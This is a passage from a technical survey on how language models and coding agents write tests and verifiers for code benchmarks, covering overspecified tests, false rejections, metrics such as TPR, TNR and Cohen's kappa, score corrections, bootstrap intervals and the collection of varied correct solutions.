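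Correcting the expected outputs could not fix test suites that added requirements missing from the description. Some required the function to raise an error on inputs the description never mentions, and a test on those inputs is unfair whatever output it expects.

These results come from a narrow setting in which the models had one attempt, with no reasoning beforehand and no chance to run anything. Under the same restrictions, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.8 wrote suites that accepted 36% and 44% of correct solutions. When Chen and colleagues turned reasoning on for a subset of 80 problems, the share rose from 49% to 79% for Opus and fell from 39% to 32% for GPT-5.1. They conclude only that reasoning did not help GPT-5.1. The share also varied with the wording of the prompt. Across four versions, one Qwen model's suites accepted between 29% and 51% of correct solutions.

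Another of their experiments suggests a partial workaround. The models received a list of 15 words and a rule such as "contains a double letter". They scored an F1 of only 0.26 to 0.48 when they listed the words that fit, but three of them scored at least 0.98 when they wrote the rule as a short program instead. A test author can sometimes do the same. For example, a check that `dedupe` returns every number from the input exactly once is easier to get right than a list of acceptable outputs, and it accepts any order. But most specifications don't reduce to one short rule, so the author has to derive the expected behaviour from prose and examples.

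### Agents that can run code

A coding agent should write better verifiers than a model with one attempt, because it can explore the task's environment, run its draft and revise it. VerifierBench measures how much better. Its 222 tasks come from six existing benchmarks: in 95 the verifier checks which functions an assistant called, in 80 it checks the records or other state an agent leaves behind, and in 47 it checks patches from SWE-bench Verified. An agent receives what a solver would receive, without the reference solution, and writes one verifier per task. Yin and colleagues then run the verifiers on 4,993 hidden solutions. Of the 1,566 correct ones, 840 are cosmetic variations on the reference and 504 take a different route or use a different implementation.

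All 19 models were worse at accepting correct solutions than at rejecting wrong ones. Their true positive rates (TPR, the share of correct solutions that the verifier passes) ranged from 21.1% to 70.2%, and their true negative rates (TNR, the share of wrong solutions that it fails) ranged from 79.2% to 96.3%. GPT-6-astra had the best overall balance, with a TPR of 67.4% and a TNR of 94.6%. The older GPT-5.1 had 35.2% and 87.1%, so newer models have improved. TPR also varied by task type, averaging 79.2% across the models for function calls, 40.2% for code and 27.7% for state.

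Most of the false rejections behind these averages come from verifiers that fail every solution to their task, right or wrong, rather than from slight strictness across all verifiers. In records from nine of the models, these verifiers account for 87.9% to 96.0% of the false rejections. In a separate batch of 222 verifiers written by GPT-6-astra, 68 to 75 rejected every solution, depending on the settings.

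A verifier that rejects everything also rejects every wrong solution, so it raises the true negative rate (TNR) and looks secure against cheating. On the state tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's verifiers accepted none of the deliberate attacks, but they accepted only 23.0% of the correct solutions.

To find out why agents deliver such verifiers, Yin and colleagues read the code and working records behind 16 of GPT-6-astra's failures. Each verifier contained at least one condition that the task doesn't impose. The verifier for the bank task described earlier left out a read-only query, and a verifier for a neighbouring task left out the same query and likewise rejected all nine correct solutions. A verifier for a task about returning goods to a shop identified office items by a list of keywords. The list lacked "headphones", so the verifier counted two items instead of three and failed every correct solution.

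The agents had tested their verifiers, but the tests could not expose these unnecessary conditions. In eight of the 16 cases, the agent never saw any correct solution pass. In the other eight, it tried only solutions that already met the condition. For the task django-11734, the agent's trial patch edited `query.py` and passed. The agent never tried a patch to an `__init__.py` file, where a valid fix could also go. Yin and colleagues call this confirmatory self-testing. Like running the reference solution in an ordinary benchmark, it gives little information about whether the verifier accepts other valid programs.

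Wrong solutions don't expose the condition either. A bad patch may break both a real requirement and the invented one, so its rejection looks justified.

Raising GPT-6-astra's reasoning effort from low to high changed its overall score by about one point or less. However, the agent could execute code only a limited number of times, and it reached that limit more often at high effort. In one setup, the number of runs that reached it rose from 4 to 77 out of 127. An agent with no executions left cannot check its final version.

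The cases come from failures the researchers selected, so they show how agents go wrong but not how often each mistake occurs. Some verifiers reject every program because they depend on replaying a series of actions that the agent never managed to execute, not because they are overspecified.

### Instructions that make verifiers looser

An agent's harness, the software that manages its model calls and tools, also affects the results. *Veritas* therefore introduces a harness designed for writing verifiers. Like the agents in VerifierBench, its agent sees the task and the starting environment but no reference solution. The harness adds three things to an ordinary coding agent.

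The first addition is a list of the evidence that the verifier will have when it runs, such as a database before and after the solver's work. If this evidence cannot show whether a solution meets a requirement, the agent must leave that requirement unchecked and not invent a substitute. The second is a searchable library of 19,603 rules covering obligations that a task leaves to the customs of its field, such as how many free bags an airline member may take. The third is a set of nine short principles for writing checks. Under these principles, the agent should judge outcomes, ignore implementation details that the task leaves open, and make each check as loose as possible while still separating correct solutions from wrong ones. For example, it should check an error's type and not its exact message, which is the change that the second `dedupe` test needs.

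The table compares this harness with seven ordinary ones, all running GLM-5.2. The scores measure agreement with the benchmarks' official verdicts, corrected for chance. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. A missing verdict counts as an error.

| Benchmark | *Veritas* | Best ordinary harness |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 0.79 | 0.73 |
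| SWE-bench Verified | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| TB-Science (scientific command-line tasks) | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Terminal-Bench | 0.47 | 0.39 |

The principles account for much of the gain on τ²-bench. Removing them lowered the score from 0.79 to 0.25, well below the 0.56 that the same agent scored with none of the additions. Given more information and no advice about restraint, the agent wrote more assertions and rejected more correct solutions. On SWE-bench Verified, removing the principles lowered the score by only 0.03. The experiment removes all nine principles at once, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the rule about loose checks. The agent's advantage also depends on the model. With GPT-5.6-sol, OpenAI's own harness did better on all three benchmarks where the researchers could compare the two.

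Even with this advice, the agent-written verifiers for Terminal-Bench discussed earlier accepted only 45% of the reference solutions. The benchmark's official verifiers tend instead to accept wrong solutions. Selection probably explains part of the difference, because benchmark developers normally notice and fix a verifier that rejects their own reference, whereas an agent working without the reference gets no such warning. On one Terminal-Bench task, harnesses from two other companies wrote verifiers that required an exact answer they had guessed, so the verifiers rejected the reference.

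### How complete the specification is

An author without the reference depends entirely on the specification, so gaps in the specification should matter a great deal. *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (Haeri and Ghelichi, 2026) tested this on 18 small Python tasks with incomplete requests. The same model wrote tests from two prompts, without seeing the code under test. One prompt contained a short informal request and told the model to cover invalid inputs and edge cases. The other added a full list of rules. Tests written from the request alone failed 33% of the already correct programs, while tests written with the rules failed none.

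The content of the rules mattered more than their format. The tests caught 27 of 30 bugs when the model had the rules as a plain paragraph, and all 30 when it wrote one test per rule. A model that planned its tests carefully but had no rules caught two. Haeri and Ghelichi illustrate a wrong guess with a test that expects a duration to read "1h 0m 0s" when the right answer is "1h".

Part of this gap follows from the study's design, because the researchers judged correctness by requirements that only one of the two test authors knew. The programs' author, who saw only the informal request, didn't know them either. In a benchmark, a test that enforces a rule hidden from the solver may be overspecified, even if it follows the rule exactly. The study supports fixing this by writing the rules down and giving them to both the test author and the solver.

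In *TestSuiteBench*, agents wrote whole test suites for 165 command-line programs from detailed specifications alone. The specifications had a median length of about 5,600 words, and the benchmark's builders revised them until they could attribute fewer than 5% of the failures among newly generated tests to the text. On average, the reference program passed 88% of the agents' tests, and it passed 96.1% of those written by Claude Opus 5. But even the best agent's tests caught only 55.5% of the mutants, which are programs that each break one requirement on purpose.

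The builders also ran a paired comparison in which GPT-5.6 Sol could run the reference program while writing its tests. The share of tests that the reference passed rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, so access to the program removed about 70% of the failures. The share of mutants caught barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%. In another comparison, on 30 of the programs, the same model wrote tests from the developers' documentation instead of the detailed specification. The share of tests that the reference passed fell from 86.7% to 75.4%, and the share of mutants caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

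A model that gets most tests right can still write suites that reject most correct programs, because wrong expected values compound across a suite just as incidental choices do. If the errors were independent, the reference would have a 0.3% chance of passing 100 tests at 94.4% accuracy per test, and a 20% chance at 98.4%.

The rise to 98.4% shows that access to the reference gives better expected values, but not whether it makes the tests less fair to other programs. These scores count a test as valid if the reference passes it, even if the test copies an incidental choice from the reference.

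### What the paired experiments leave open

Several of these studies change one thing about what the test author sees and hold the rest fixed.

| Study | Conditions compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Konstantinou and colleagues, 2026 | Tests before any code; tests after faulty code | 25% and 14% of faults caught |
| Huang and colleagues | Description with correct code; with incorrect code | 80.4% and 57.1% of tests pass on the correct solution |
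| Zhong and colleagues | Correct reference in view; broken reference in view | Every verdict right on 52–68% and 21–46% of tasks |
| *TestSuiteBench* | Specification alone; specification and running program | 94.4% and 98.4% of tests pass on the reference |
| Haeri and Ghelichi | Informal request; full rules (no code in either) | 33% and 0% of correct programs rejected |

None of these studies settles whether to hide a correct reference from test writers. That would take an experiment in which the same author writes tests for the same tasks with and without the reference, and researchers run both sets on many correct programs that differ from it. Chen and colleagues have a pool of correct programs, but their test writers all worked without the reference. The test writers in Zhong and colleagues' study could all see a reference, and the study has only a rough equivalent of alternative programs.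 Comparing results across benchmarks gives weak evidence about the reference's effect. GPT-5.6-sol raised false alarms on 23% of tasks with the reference in view and, in VerifierBench, failed to accept 43% of correct solutions without it, but the first figure counts tasks with a single requirement and the second counts solutions to whole tasks.

Until someone runs that experiment, there is still a reason to write the tests first and bring in the reference afterwards. Mistakes made without the reference tend to show up when the tests are run on it. Among the Qwen suites that accepted the reference solution, false rejections of other correct programs fell to about 5% or less, though for one of the models the rate rose from 1% to 6.4% when the programs came from unrelated models. The same check would expose a verifier that rejects everything, but not choices copied from the reference. The low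 rates probably overstate how well the method works, since most HumanEval problems have one right answer per input and leave little to overspecify.

The benefit of writing tests without seeing the reference solution depends on what happens when the reference fails a test. Someone has to check the specification and decide whether the test or the reference is wrong. If the author instead edits the test until the reference passes, as an unsupervised agent often will, they copy the reference's incidental choices into the test anyway.

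## Measuring false rejections and false acceptances

Researchers measure a verifier's mistakes by running it on programs they already know to be correct or incorrect. They treat the verifier as a binary classifier, a procedure that sorts cases into two classes, and count the correct programs it rejects and the incorrect programs it accepts. The labelled programs form a solution pool and may come from contest archives, AI models or deliberate changes to the reference solution.

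Suppose the pool for `dedupe` has 20 correct programs and 10 wrong ones, and the second test now checks only the error's type, not its message. The first test still requires a specific output order, so it rejects eight correct programs that return the numbers in a different order. The tests also accept one wrong program, which looks for a missing value only at the end of the list.

| | Pass | Fail | Total |
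|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 12 | 8 (false rejections) | 20 |
| Wrong programs | 1 (false acceptance) | 9 | 10 |

### What each measure hides

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct programs that pass. It is also called recall, sensitivity, fidelity or the acceptance rate in some papers. The true negative rate (TNR), also called specificity or the kill rate, is the share of wrong programs that fail.

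| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| TPR, or recall | 12 / 20 | 60% |
| TNR | 9 / 10 | 90% |
| Precision | 12 / 13 | 92% |
| Normalized balanced accuracy | 60 + 90 − 100 | 50 |
| Cohen's kappa | (0.700 − 0.478) / (1 − 0.478) | 0.43 |

TPR and TNR mean little alone, because a verifier that gives every program the same verdict scores 100% on one of them. *Auditing and Decomposing Feedback-Driven Evolution in LLM Test Generation* (2026) points out that a single arbitrary expected output can make a verifier reject every program, so it is easy to write such a verifier by accident.

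Precision is the share of passing programs that are correct. It matters to anyone who trains a model on the programs that pass, but it ignores the correct programs that the tests rejected. If a suite passed only one of 30 correct programs and no wrong ones, its precision would be 100%. Precision also depends on who wrote the programs. He, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *HARDTESTGEN*, ran the same tests on programs from several models. On the hardest contest problems, precision was 56% for a small Qwen model's programs and 82% for GPT-4o's, while recall was about the same (95% and 96%). Precision was presumably higher for GPT-4o partly because it wrote fewer wrong programs, so fewer could pass.

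Normalized balanced accuracy, the main score in VerifierBench, is TPR + TNR − 100, with both rates in percent. A perfect verifier scores 100, and one that always gives the same verdict or flips a coin scores 0. The score doesn't show which error the verifier makes. A suite with a TPR of 90% and a TNR of 60% would score 50, the same as the `dedupe` suite, but it would need stricter tests, while the `dedupe` suite needs a looser test.

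Cohen's kappa is the chance-corrected score that *Veritas* reports:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the share of programs on which the verdict matches the label, which is 21/30, or 0.700, in the example. The chance term *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the verdicts were unrelated to the labels but the overall shares stayed the same. The suite passes 13 of the 30 programs and 20 are labeled correct, so *p*ₑ is (13/30 × 20/30) + (17/30 × 10/30) = 0.478.

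Kappa also depends on the mix of programs in the pool. If the pool gained 180 correct programs and the tests passed 60% of them, as before, TPR, TNR and normalized balanced accuracy would stay the same, but precision would rise from 92% to 99% and kappa would fall from 0.43 to 0.11. If a report gives TPR, TNR and the number of programs in each class, readers can calculate the other metrics.

### From the pass rate to the solve rate

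Someone who runs a benchmark sees only how many programs pass. Let *s* be the solver's true solve rate, the share of its programs that are correct. Correct programs pass at the rate TPR, and wrong programs pass at the rate 1 − TNR, so

observed pass rate = *s* × TPR + (1 − *s*) × (1 − TNR).

If a solver gets 70% of its programs right and the `dedupe` tests grade them, its expected score is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.45. Solving the equation for *s* gives

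*s* = (observed pass rate + TNR − 1) / (TPR + TNR − 1).

With the numbers from the example, this is 0.35 / 0.50, which recovers the true 70%.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply it to language models that grade other models' answers. The algebra is the same for a test suite.

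The denominator, called Youden's *J*, is normalized balanced accuracy written as a fraction. When *s* rises by one point, the observed pass rate rises by *J* points, so at *J* = 0.5 the observed difference between two solvers is half the real one. The correction restores the real difference but also doubles any error in the observed rate. At *J* = 0 the verdicts carry no information about correctness, and the formula is undefined.

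TPR and TNR are themselves estimates, often from few programs. If 14 of the 20 correct programs had passed instead of 12, the same 45% pass rate would have given a corrected solve rate of 58%. If only 10 had passed, it would have given 88%. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the TNR estimate for one dataset rested on three labelled cases, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026), the correction cut a difference between two conditions from 11.3 points to 3.2. Once the researchers allowed for uncertainty in the error rates, the interval for the corrected difference ran from −14.6 to +19.7, so they drew no conclusion from it.

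### Solvers who write different programs

The correction works even if the solver's share of correct programs differs from the pool's, because TPR describes only correct programs and TNR only wrong ones. But it assumes that the solver's correct programs pass as often as the pool's correct programs, and that its wrong programs pass as often as the pool's wrong programs.

This assumption is hard to defend for an overspecified test. The `dedupe` suite passes every correct program that keeps the original order and fails every other correct program, rather than rejecting each one at random with a 40% chance. Its TPR is 60% because 12 of the pool's 20 correct programs kept the order, and it might be different for programs written by another group of programmers.

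Suppose two solvers both get 70% of their programs right, and wrong programs pass at the same rate as before. If 90% of the first solver's correct programs keep the order but only 30% of the second's do, they score 66% and 24%. Correcting these scores with the pool's rates gives 112% and 28%. The 112% is impossible, but the 28% looks plausible even though the true figure is 70%.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem with language models as graders. When Mistral Large graded answers to biology questions, its *J* was 0.38 on Qwen 2.5's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Correcting both models' scores with one shared set of error rates could reverse this comparison between the models, giving a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. In simulations where *J* was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the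 shared correction was further from the truth than the raw scores.

The same error rates can safely be used for different solvers if the verdict depends only on whether an answer is correct. An overspecified test doesn't meet this condition by definition, because its verdict on a correct program also depends on an incidental choice.

TNR can vary between solvers too. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), a Qwen model that checked mathematical solutions caught 68% of a small Llama model's wrong solutions and 17% of a stronger Qwen model's. The stronger model's mistakes were more coherent and harder to spot. Test suites may not follow this pattern, because they run the program instead of reading it, but a stronger solver's remaining bugs are plausibly the ones that tests miss.

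Fiedler advises estimating *J* separately for each model before sharing any error rates. For a benchmark, this means labelling a sample of each solver's programs, including some that failed. The extra labelling removes much of the saving in effort that made the correction attractive.

### Averaging over tasks or programs

A benchmark has many tasks, each with its own verifier, and the overall TPR depends on how researchers combine the results. If one task has 90 correct programs that all pass and another has 10 that all fail, pooling the programs gives a TPR of 90%, while averaging the two tasks' rates gives 50%. The pooled rate is the share of all correct programs in the collection that passed. The average over tasks describes the typical verifier and keeps a task with many submissions from dominating. Yin and colleagues weight tasks equally in their main scores, whereas *Veritas* computes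 kappa over all programs together.

Both averages can hide how errors are spread across tasks. A TPR of 60% could mean that every verifier rejects 40% of correct programs, or that 40% of verifiers reject every correct program and the rest reject none. In the second case, no solver can pass the affected tasks. Most false rejections in VerifierBench were of this kind, and *CodeContests+* found over 4,000 contest problems in an older dataset whose tests passed at most a tenth of correct programs. A histogram of TPR by task would distinguish the two cases.

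*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports average rates and stricter, all-or-nothing measures for each task. Its benchmark runs model-written tests on an average of 45 correct and 89 wrong patches per task. In the best configuration, which used GPT-5.6-sol, the tests rejected 88.6% of wrong patches and accepted 50.2% of correct ones on average. They rejected every wrong patch on 47.7% of tasks and accepted every correct patch on 28.6%. They did both, and also reproduced the original bug, on only 9.2% of tasks.

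These all-or-nothing rates fall as the pool grows. A suite that independently caught each wrong patch with 99% probability would catch all 89 only about 41% of the time. Scores from pools of different sizes therefore aren't comparable, so Lu and colleagues keep the pool fixed when they compare models.

### Crashes and missing verdicts

Sometimes a verifier crashes, runs out of time or returns unreadable output. Suppose that happened in eight of the 17 failing `dedupe` runs, four with correct programs and four with wrong ones. There are three common ways to count these eight runs.

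| Treatment of the eight runs | TPR | TNR | Normalized balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count each as a fail | 60% | 90% | 50 |
| Leave them out | 75% | 83% | 58 |
| Count each as a mistake | 60% | 50% | 10 |

Counting a missing verdict as a rejection matches how solvers are scored, since benchmarks such as SWE-bench treat a missing result as a failure. But it also gives a broken verifier credit for rejecting wrong programs that it never judged. Leaving out runs without a verdict measures only the judgements the verifier makes, but lets it improve its score by crashing on hard cases. Yin and colleagues, Lu and colleagues, and *Veritas* all give no credit for a missing verdict in their main scores.

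Counting missing verdicts as mistakes can reverse a ranking. In the *Veritas* comparison on Terminal-Bench, a harness called pi had the best agreement on the programs it judged, with a kappa of 0.67. But it returned no verdict on 67 of 189 programs, and counting those as mistakes lowered its kappa to 0.05.

Even the strict treatment can give equally useless verifiers different scores. In VerifierBench, a verifier that returns no verdicts scores −100, while one that catches its own internal error and returns "fail" every time scores 0. Yin and colleagues publish separate counts of explicit fails and missing verdicts, which make such cases visible. Depending on the model, explicit fails accounted for 57% to 100% of the correct solutions that its verifiers did not accept.

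### One bad test, many errors

Errors within a task are correlated. If a test wrongly requires a particular order, it rejects every correct program that uses another order, and adding 50 more such programs to the pool will produce 50 more false rejections from the same fault. A confidence interval calculated as if the programs were independent will be too narrow.

With 50 tasks, 20 correct programs per task, and an overall TPR of 60%, the 95% margin of error would be about 3 percentage points if all 1,000 verdicts were independent. If all 20 programs in each task shared the same verdict, there would effectively be only 50 observations, and the margin would be about 14 points. Real data lie somewhere between these extremes. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a formula for a clustered standard error, which accounts for correlation between results in the same group.

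A simpler method is to resample whole tasks, a form of bootstrap:

1. Draw as many tasks as the benchmark has, at random and with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Bring along every program that belongs to each drawn task.
3. Recompute TPR, TNR or any other measure.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

*Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) used this method to calculate intervals for pass rates on 15 tasks with five attempts each. These intervals were typically about 1.5 times as wide as those that treated the attempts as independent. Lu and colleagues also resampled tasks, and the interval for their best score of 9.2% ran from 7.0% to 11.5%. The leads over the next two models in their main table were not statistically significant, even with more than 82,000 patches in the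 pool.

Formulas that assume a normal distribution become unreliable with few tasks, and *Position* (2025) advises against them below a few hundred data points. Tasks may also be related, since those from one software project share code and often test-writing habits. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) found that keeping each project's share of tasks fixed during resampling barely changed the leading group on five SWE-bench variants. This method does not account for habits that affect a whole project's tests. Accounting for them would require treating each project's tasks as a cluster.

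Resampling tasks doesn't make up for having too few programs per task, either. *AetherCode* (2025), a benchmark of contest problems, reports a TPR and TNR of 100% on its collected solutions, with at least five correct and 20 wrong ones per problem. A suite that rejects 45% of valid programs would still accept all five in a random sample about 5% of the time. *AetherCode*'s experts also wrote tests to fail the wrong programs in the collection, so its TNR is little evidence that the tests catch new kinds of mistakes.

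### Proving that a verdict is wrong

All of these measures depend on labeling programs correct or wrong, and "wrong" is much easier to establish. A program is correct if its result lies in *S*(*x*), the set of permitted results, for every valid input *x*, and wrong otherwise. One run can therefore prove a program wrong, but even many passing runs usually leave some valid inputs untried.

A single input on which a passing program breaks the specification proves a false acceptance. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* counts a false acceptance only when there is such a counterexample. People can still disagree about what the specification requires. Two of the study's authors, who did not know the verdicts, examined 15 of the patches counted as false acceptances. One judged 10 of them incorrect, and the other judged 12 incorrect.

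A damaged version of a correct solution may still be correct. *Veritas* made 133 altered versions of Terminal-Bench reference results, for example by cutting a script short or corrupting an output file. The official tests accepted 44 of them. Manual review found that 34 of the 44 still met every requirement, often because the cut had removed something irrelevant, so only ten were false acceptances.

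Proving a false rejection requires showing that the failing program is correct. Loosening the tests until it passes doesn't show this, because looser tests accept more incorrect programs as well as more correct ones. When Aggarwal and Hu regraded failed patches with loosened tests, 72% passed on tasks that their judges had flagged as overspecified, but 32% also passed on control tasks, where the researchers forced a loosening. Someone still has to check whether the patches that change verdict are correct.

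It is easier to prove that an assertion is overspecified than to prove that a program was falsely rejected. A reviewer only has to find one result that the specification permits and the assertion rejects, such as `[1, 2, 3]` for `dedupe`. The program that produced this result may still be wrong for another reason, in which case the fail verdict is correct even though the assertion is overspecified. The number of overspecified assertions can therefore differ from the number of false rejections.

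To avoid this work, many studies take their labels from an existing test suite. *SWEPatchTest* labels a patch "correct" if it passes the official tests. The official tests then have a TPR and TNR of 100% by construction, and if a new suite accepts a patch that they unfairly reject, this counts as a false acceptance. Lu and colleagues reduce the risk by first removing tasks whose official tests look weak or tied to the reference, but some cases remain. In one, a setting in the web server Caddy should allow several network addresses. The official tests check the order of the addresses, while the model-written tests ignore it but require an error for an empty setting. The issue mentions neither requirement. By the specification, the model-written tests are too strict about the empty setting, but the official tests may be too strict about the order.

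A low TPR against borrowed labels is therefore ambiguous. *CodeContests+* attributes it mainly to flawed tests, while *CodeHacker* (2026), which generates inputs to break accepted contest programs, attributes it to wrong programs that the older judge had accepted. The pattern of failures can suggest which explanation is right. According to *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, when several different tests reject the same family of programs, those programs probably lack a required property. When only one test rejects many programs previously counted as correct, the test is more likely to be too slow, ambiguous or outside the specification. This helps a reviewer decide what to read first, but it can mislead, because a single well-chosen input may expose a bug that most of the programs share.

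## Collecting varied correct solutions and running the tests on them

The direct way to look for false rejections is to run the tests on correct programs that differ from the reference solution. The procedure has five steps:

1. Collect programs from several unrelated sources, including programs that the current tests rejected.
2. Label each program correct or wrong without using the tests under suspicion.
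3. Measure how much the correct programs differ from each other and from the reference.
4. Run the verifier on every program, more than once, and record each verdict.
5. For each correct program that fails, find the assertion that failed and look for the part of the specification that justifies it.

When Yin and colleagues read failed verifiers, they blamed a check for a rejection only if the task's public requirements permitted the property that the check had rejected. Following this rule in the last step helps a reviewer avoid mistaking a crash, a timeout or a mislabelled program for an overspecified test.

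Running the reference solution first makes sense because it exposes any verifier that rejects every program. A published benchmark's tests have normally passed that check already, so only other correct programs can reveal the remaining faults.

### Where the programs come from

| Source | Evidence of correctness besides the suspect tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted human submissions | The contest site's private tests | Exist mainly for contest problems |
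| Patches from different AI agents | Usually none | Agents may share a model or its habits |
| Independent rewrites | Comparison with the original software | The model may remember the original |
| Deliberate variants | An argument that the change is harmless | Cover only the differences their author thought of |

Human contest submissions are probably as independent as a pool of solutions can be, since thousands of strangers wrote them in competition with each other. The contest site has also already judged them, using tests that the benchmark builder never saw. But contest problems are short and self-contained, and no similar pool of accepted human fixes exists for a single bug in a project like Django.

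For bugs in real projects, patches from AI agents are easier to get, but their labels usually come from the official tests. A pool of patches that passed those tests cannot reveal a false rejection. In the django-16667 task, for example, the obvious repair returns the values that the user submitted, but it fails the official test and so would be missing from the pool. The failed patches are the ones to examine, especially when several strong agents fail on the same assertion.

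An independent rewrite comes from someone who has the specification but has never seen the reference, which is hard to guarantee with AI models. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines*, researchers deleted the core module of the scientific package deepimpute and had models rebuild it from the paper, the documentation and the remaining code. The rebuilt modules' line-by-line similarity to the original ranged from 0.51 to 0.96 (1 means identical). The module that scored 0.96 reproduced the original's internal variable names and printed messages, a strong sign that the model was recalling the original. The researchers then renamed the package and its classes, functions, arguments and files, and removed references to the paper. Similarity fell to between 0.03 and 0.44, while no model's pass rate fell. Renaming may be a simple way to get rewrites that are less like copies,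 although the models may still remember the underlying method.

Researchers can create variants deliberately by changing a known correct solution. VerifierBench has 840 cosmetic variants, which change formatting or other irrelevant details, and 504 variants that use a different implementation or reach the result in a different way. Yin and colleagues labeled each variant based on the task's requirements and the change they had made, before running any verifier on it.

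One of the benchmark's tasks involves a DNA-analysis tool with an optional argument, `mutation_type`, whose documented default is "insertion". A call that omits the argument does the same thing as one that passes "insertion", so both are correct. A verifier written by the model Qwen3.7 Plus treated the missing argument as empty. The agent's trial solutions always included the argument, so they could not expose the mistake.

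Cosmetic variants are more useful for checking verifiers that inspect the patch itself than for checking ordinary test suites. A suite that only runs the program doesn't check variable names or spacing, so it will give a reformatted patch the same verdict as the original. In VerifierBench, some verifiers written by GPT-5.5 required particular text or a particular repair location, and rejected valid fixes before running them.

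### Programs that share assumptions

A benchmark builder may learn little more from twenty programs written by one model than from a single program. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation*, studied a related issue in tests for contest problems. They plotted the errors in model-written and human-written programs so that similar errors appeared close together. The models' errors clustered tightly, while the human errors were widely scattered. Tests built mainly from model-generated data also missed human bugs much more often than model bugs. Ma and colleagues call this a "homogenization trap", in which the tests concentrate on the mistakes that models tend to make.

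Their evidence concerns wrong programs and the tests that catch them. Extending it to correct programs is a plausible inference. A model that tends to make the same mistakes probably also tends to make the same choices where a specification leaves them open. If a model always writes a `dedupe` that keeps the original order, all of its solutions will pass a test that requires that order, and the test will look fair. The risk is greatest when the same model, or a closely related one, also wrote the tests or the reference.

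Comparing behaviour is a better guide to this kind of variety than comparing lines of text, because two programs can share almost no text and still make the same choice wherever the specification allows several. The builder can run every correct program on the same inputs, record the outputs, error messages and any stored data, and group programs whose records match. Twenty correct `dedupe` programs might form only two or three groups. The number of groups depends on the inputs, because programs that differ on some inputs can match on others. Ma and colleagues use a similar count for tests, recording the pattern of errors that each test detects and counting the distinct patterns.

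### How many programs are enough

Suppose a test suite falsely rejects a share *f* of the valid solutions that solvers might write. If the pool holds *n* independent valid solutions, the chance that at least one of them fails is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one rejection, (1 − *f*)ⁿ must be at most 0.05, so *n* must be at least ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *f*).

| Share of valid solutions falsely rejected | Independent solutions needed |
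|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 20% | 14 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |

The reference solution doesn't count towards these numbers, because the tests have usually been adjusted until it passes.

Programs from related sources count for less than their number. Ma and colleagues use a standard formula from survey sampling to estimate how much correlated tests are worth. With *n* tests and an average correlation of ρ between their results, the effective number is about

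*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ).

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much correlation weakens a pool. At ρ = 0.1, 29 programs are equivalent to about 7.6 independent ones, and their chance of exposing a 10% rejection rate falls from 95% to about 55%. However many similar programs are added, the pool's effective size never exceeds 1/ρ, or 10, and the chance of seeing a rejection levels off at about 65%, so a few programs from a new source would help more than another hundred from the old one.

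A clean result from a small pool is weak evidence. If *n* independent programs all pass, the builder can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rejection rates above 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). For 100 programs that limit is about 3%. VerifierBench's software-repair tasks each have about three valid variants besides the reference, which puts the limit at about 63%. A test that rejects half of all valid patches would still accept three independent ones about one time in eight.

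These numbers apply to programs collected at random. Someone who already suspects a particular assertion needs only one program that makes the other choice, such as a `dedupe` that sorts. Deliberate variants are therefore an easy way to check the open choices that the builder can list, while a random pool helps find the ones nobody listed. For a benchmark of several hundred tasks, a sensible compromise might be to collect six or so varied solutions per task, which would catch the worst tests, and to use larger pools for tasks where strong solvers keep failing.

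### What large pools found in contest problems

Contest archives make it possible to run the check on a very large scale. *CodeContests+* sampled up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions for each problem in an older dataset, CodeContests, and kept the 10,166 problems that had at least ten of each, for a total of 1.72 million submissions. Running about 200 tests on each submission took more than 300 million program runs on a cluster with 25,000 processor cores.

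The researchers found two main reasons why the old tests rejected nearly all correct submissions on more than 4,000 problems. They illustrate both with a topological sorting problem. The program receives a list of items, some of which must come before others, and has to print them in a valid order.

The first reason was illegal input. If item A must come before B and B before A, no valid order exists, and the problem statement guarantees that such inputs won't occur. The old dataset included inputs made by randomly altering existing ones, which can easily break such a guarantee. *CodeContests+* used a model to write validators, programs that check whether an input obeys the problem's rules, and only 67.1% of the old dataset's 1.18 million generated tests passed. The specification doesn't define a correct output for an illegal input, so whatever the reference solution printed is an incidental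 choice.

The second reason was that many problems have more than one right answer. With *n* items there can be up to *n*! valid orders, but the old tests stored only one. The first `dedupe` test has the same fault. The new dataset fixes it with output checkers, which are programs that decide whether an answer is valid.

After both repairs, almost twice as many problems had a TPR and TNR of at least 90%. The number of tests mattered much less than their validity. Even the smallest version of the new dataset, with a quarter as many tests per problem as the old one, had over 80% more problems that met this standard.

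Li, Choi and colleagues (2022) built the old dataset to train and evaluate AlphaCode, an early system for solving contest problems, and described it in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*. They were mainly worried about false acceptances. In earlier datasets, 30% to 60% of the programs that passed all the tests were wrong, and they reduced this to 4% in theirs. They also guarded against bad tests by keeping an altered input only if 30 correct solutions produced the same output for it. It is unclear how so many faulty tests survived this check.

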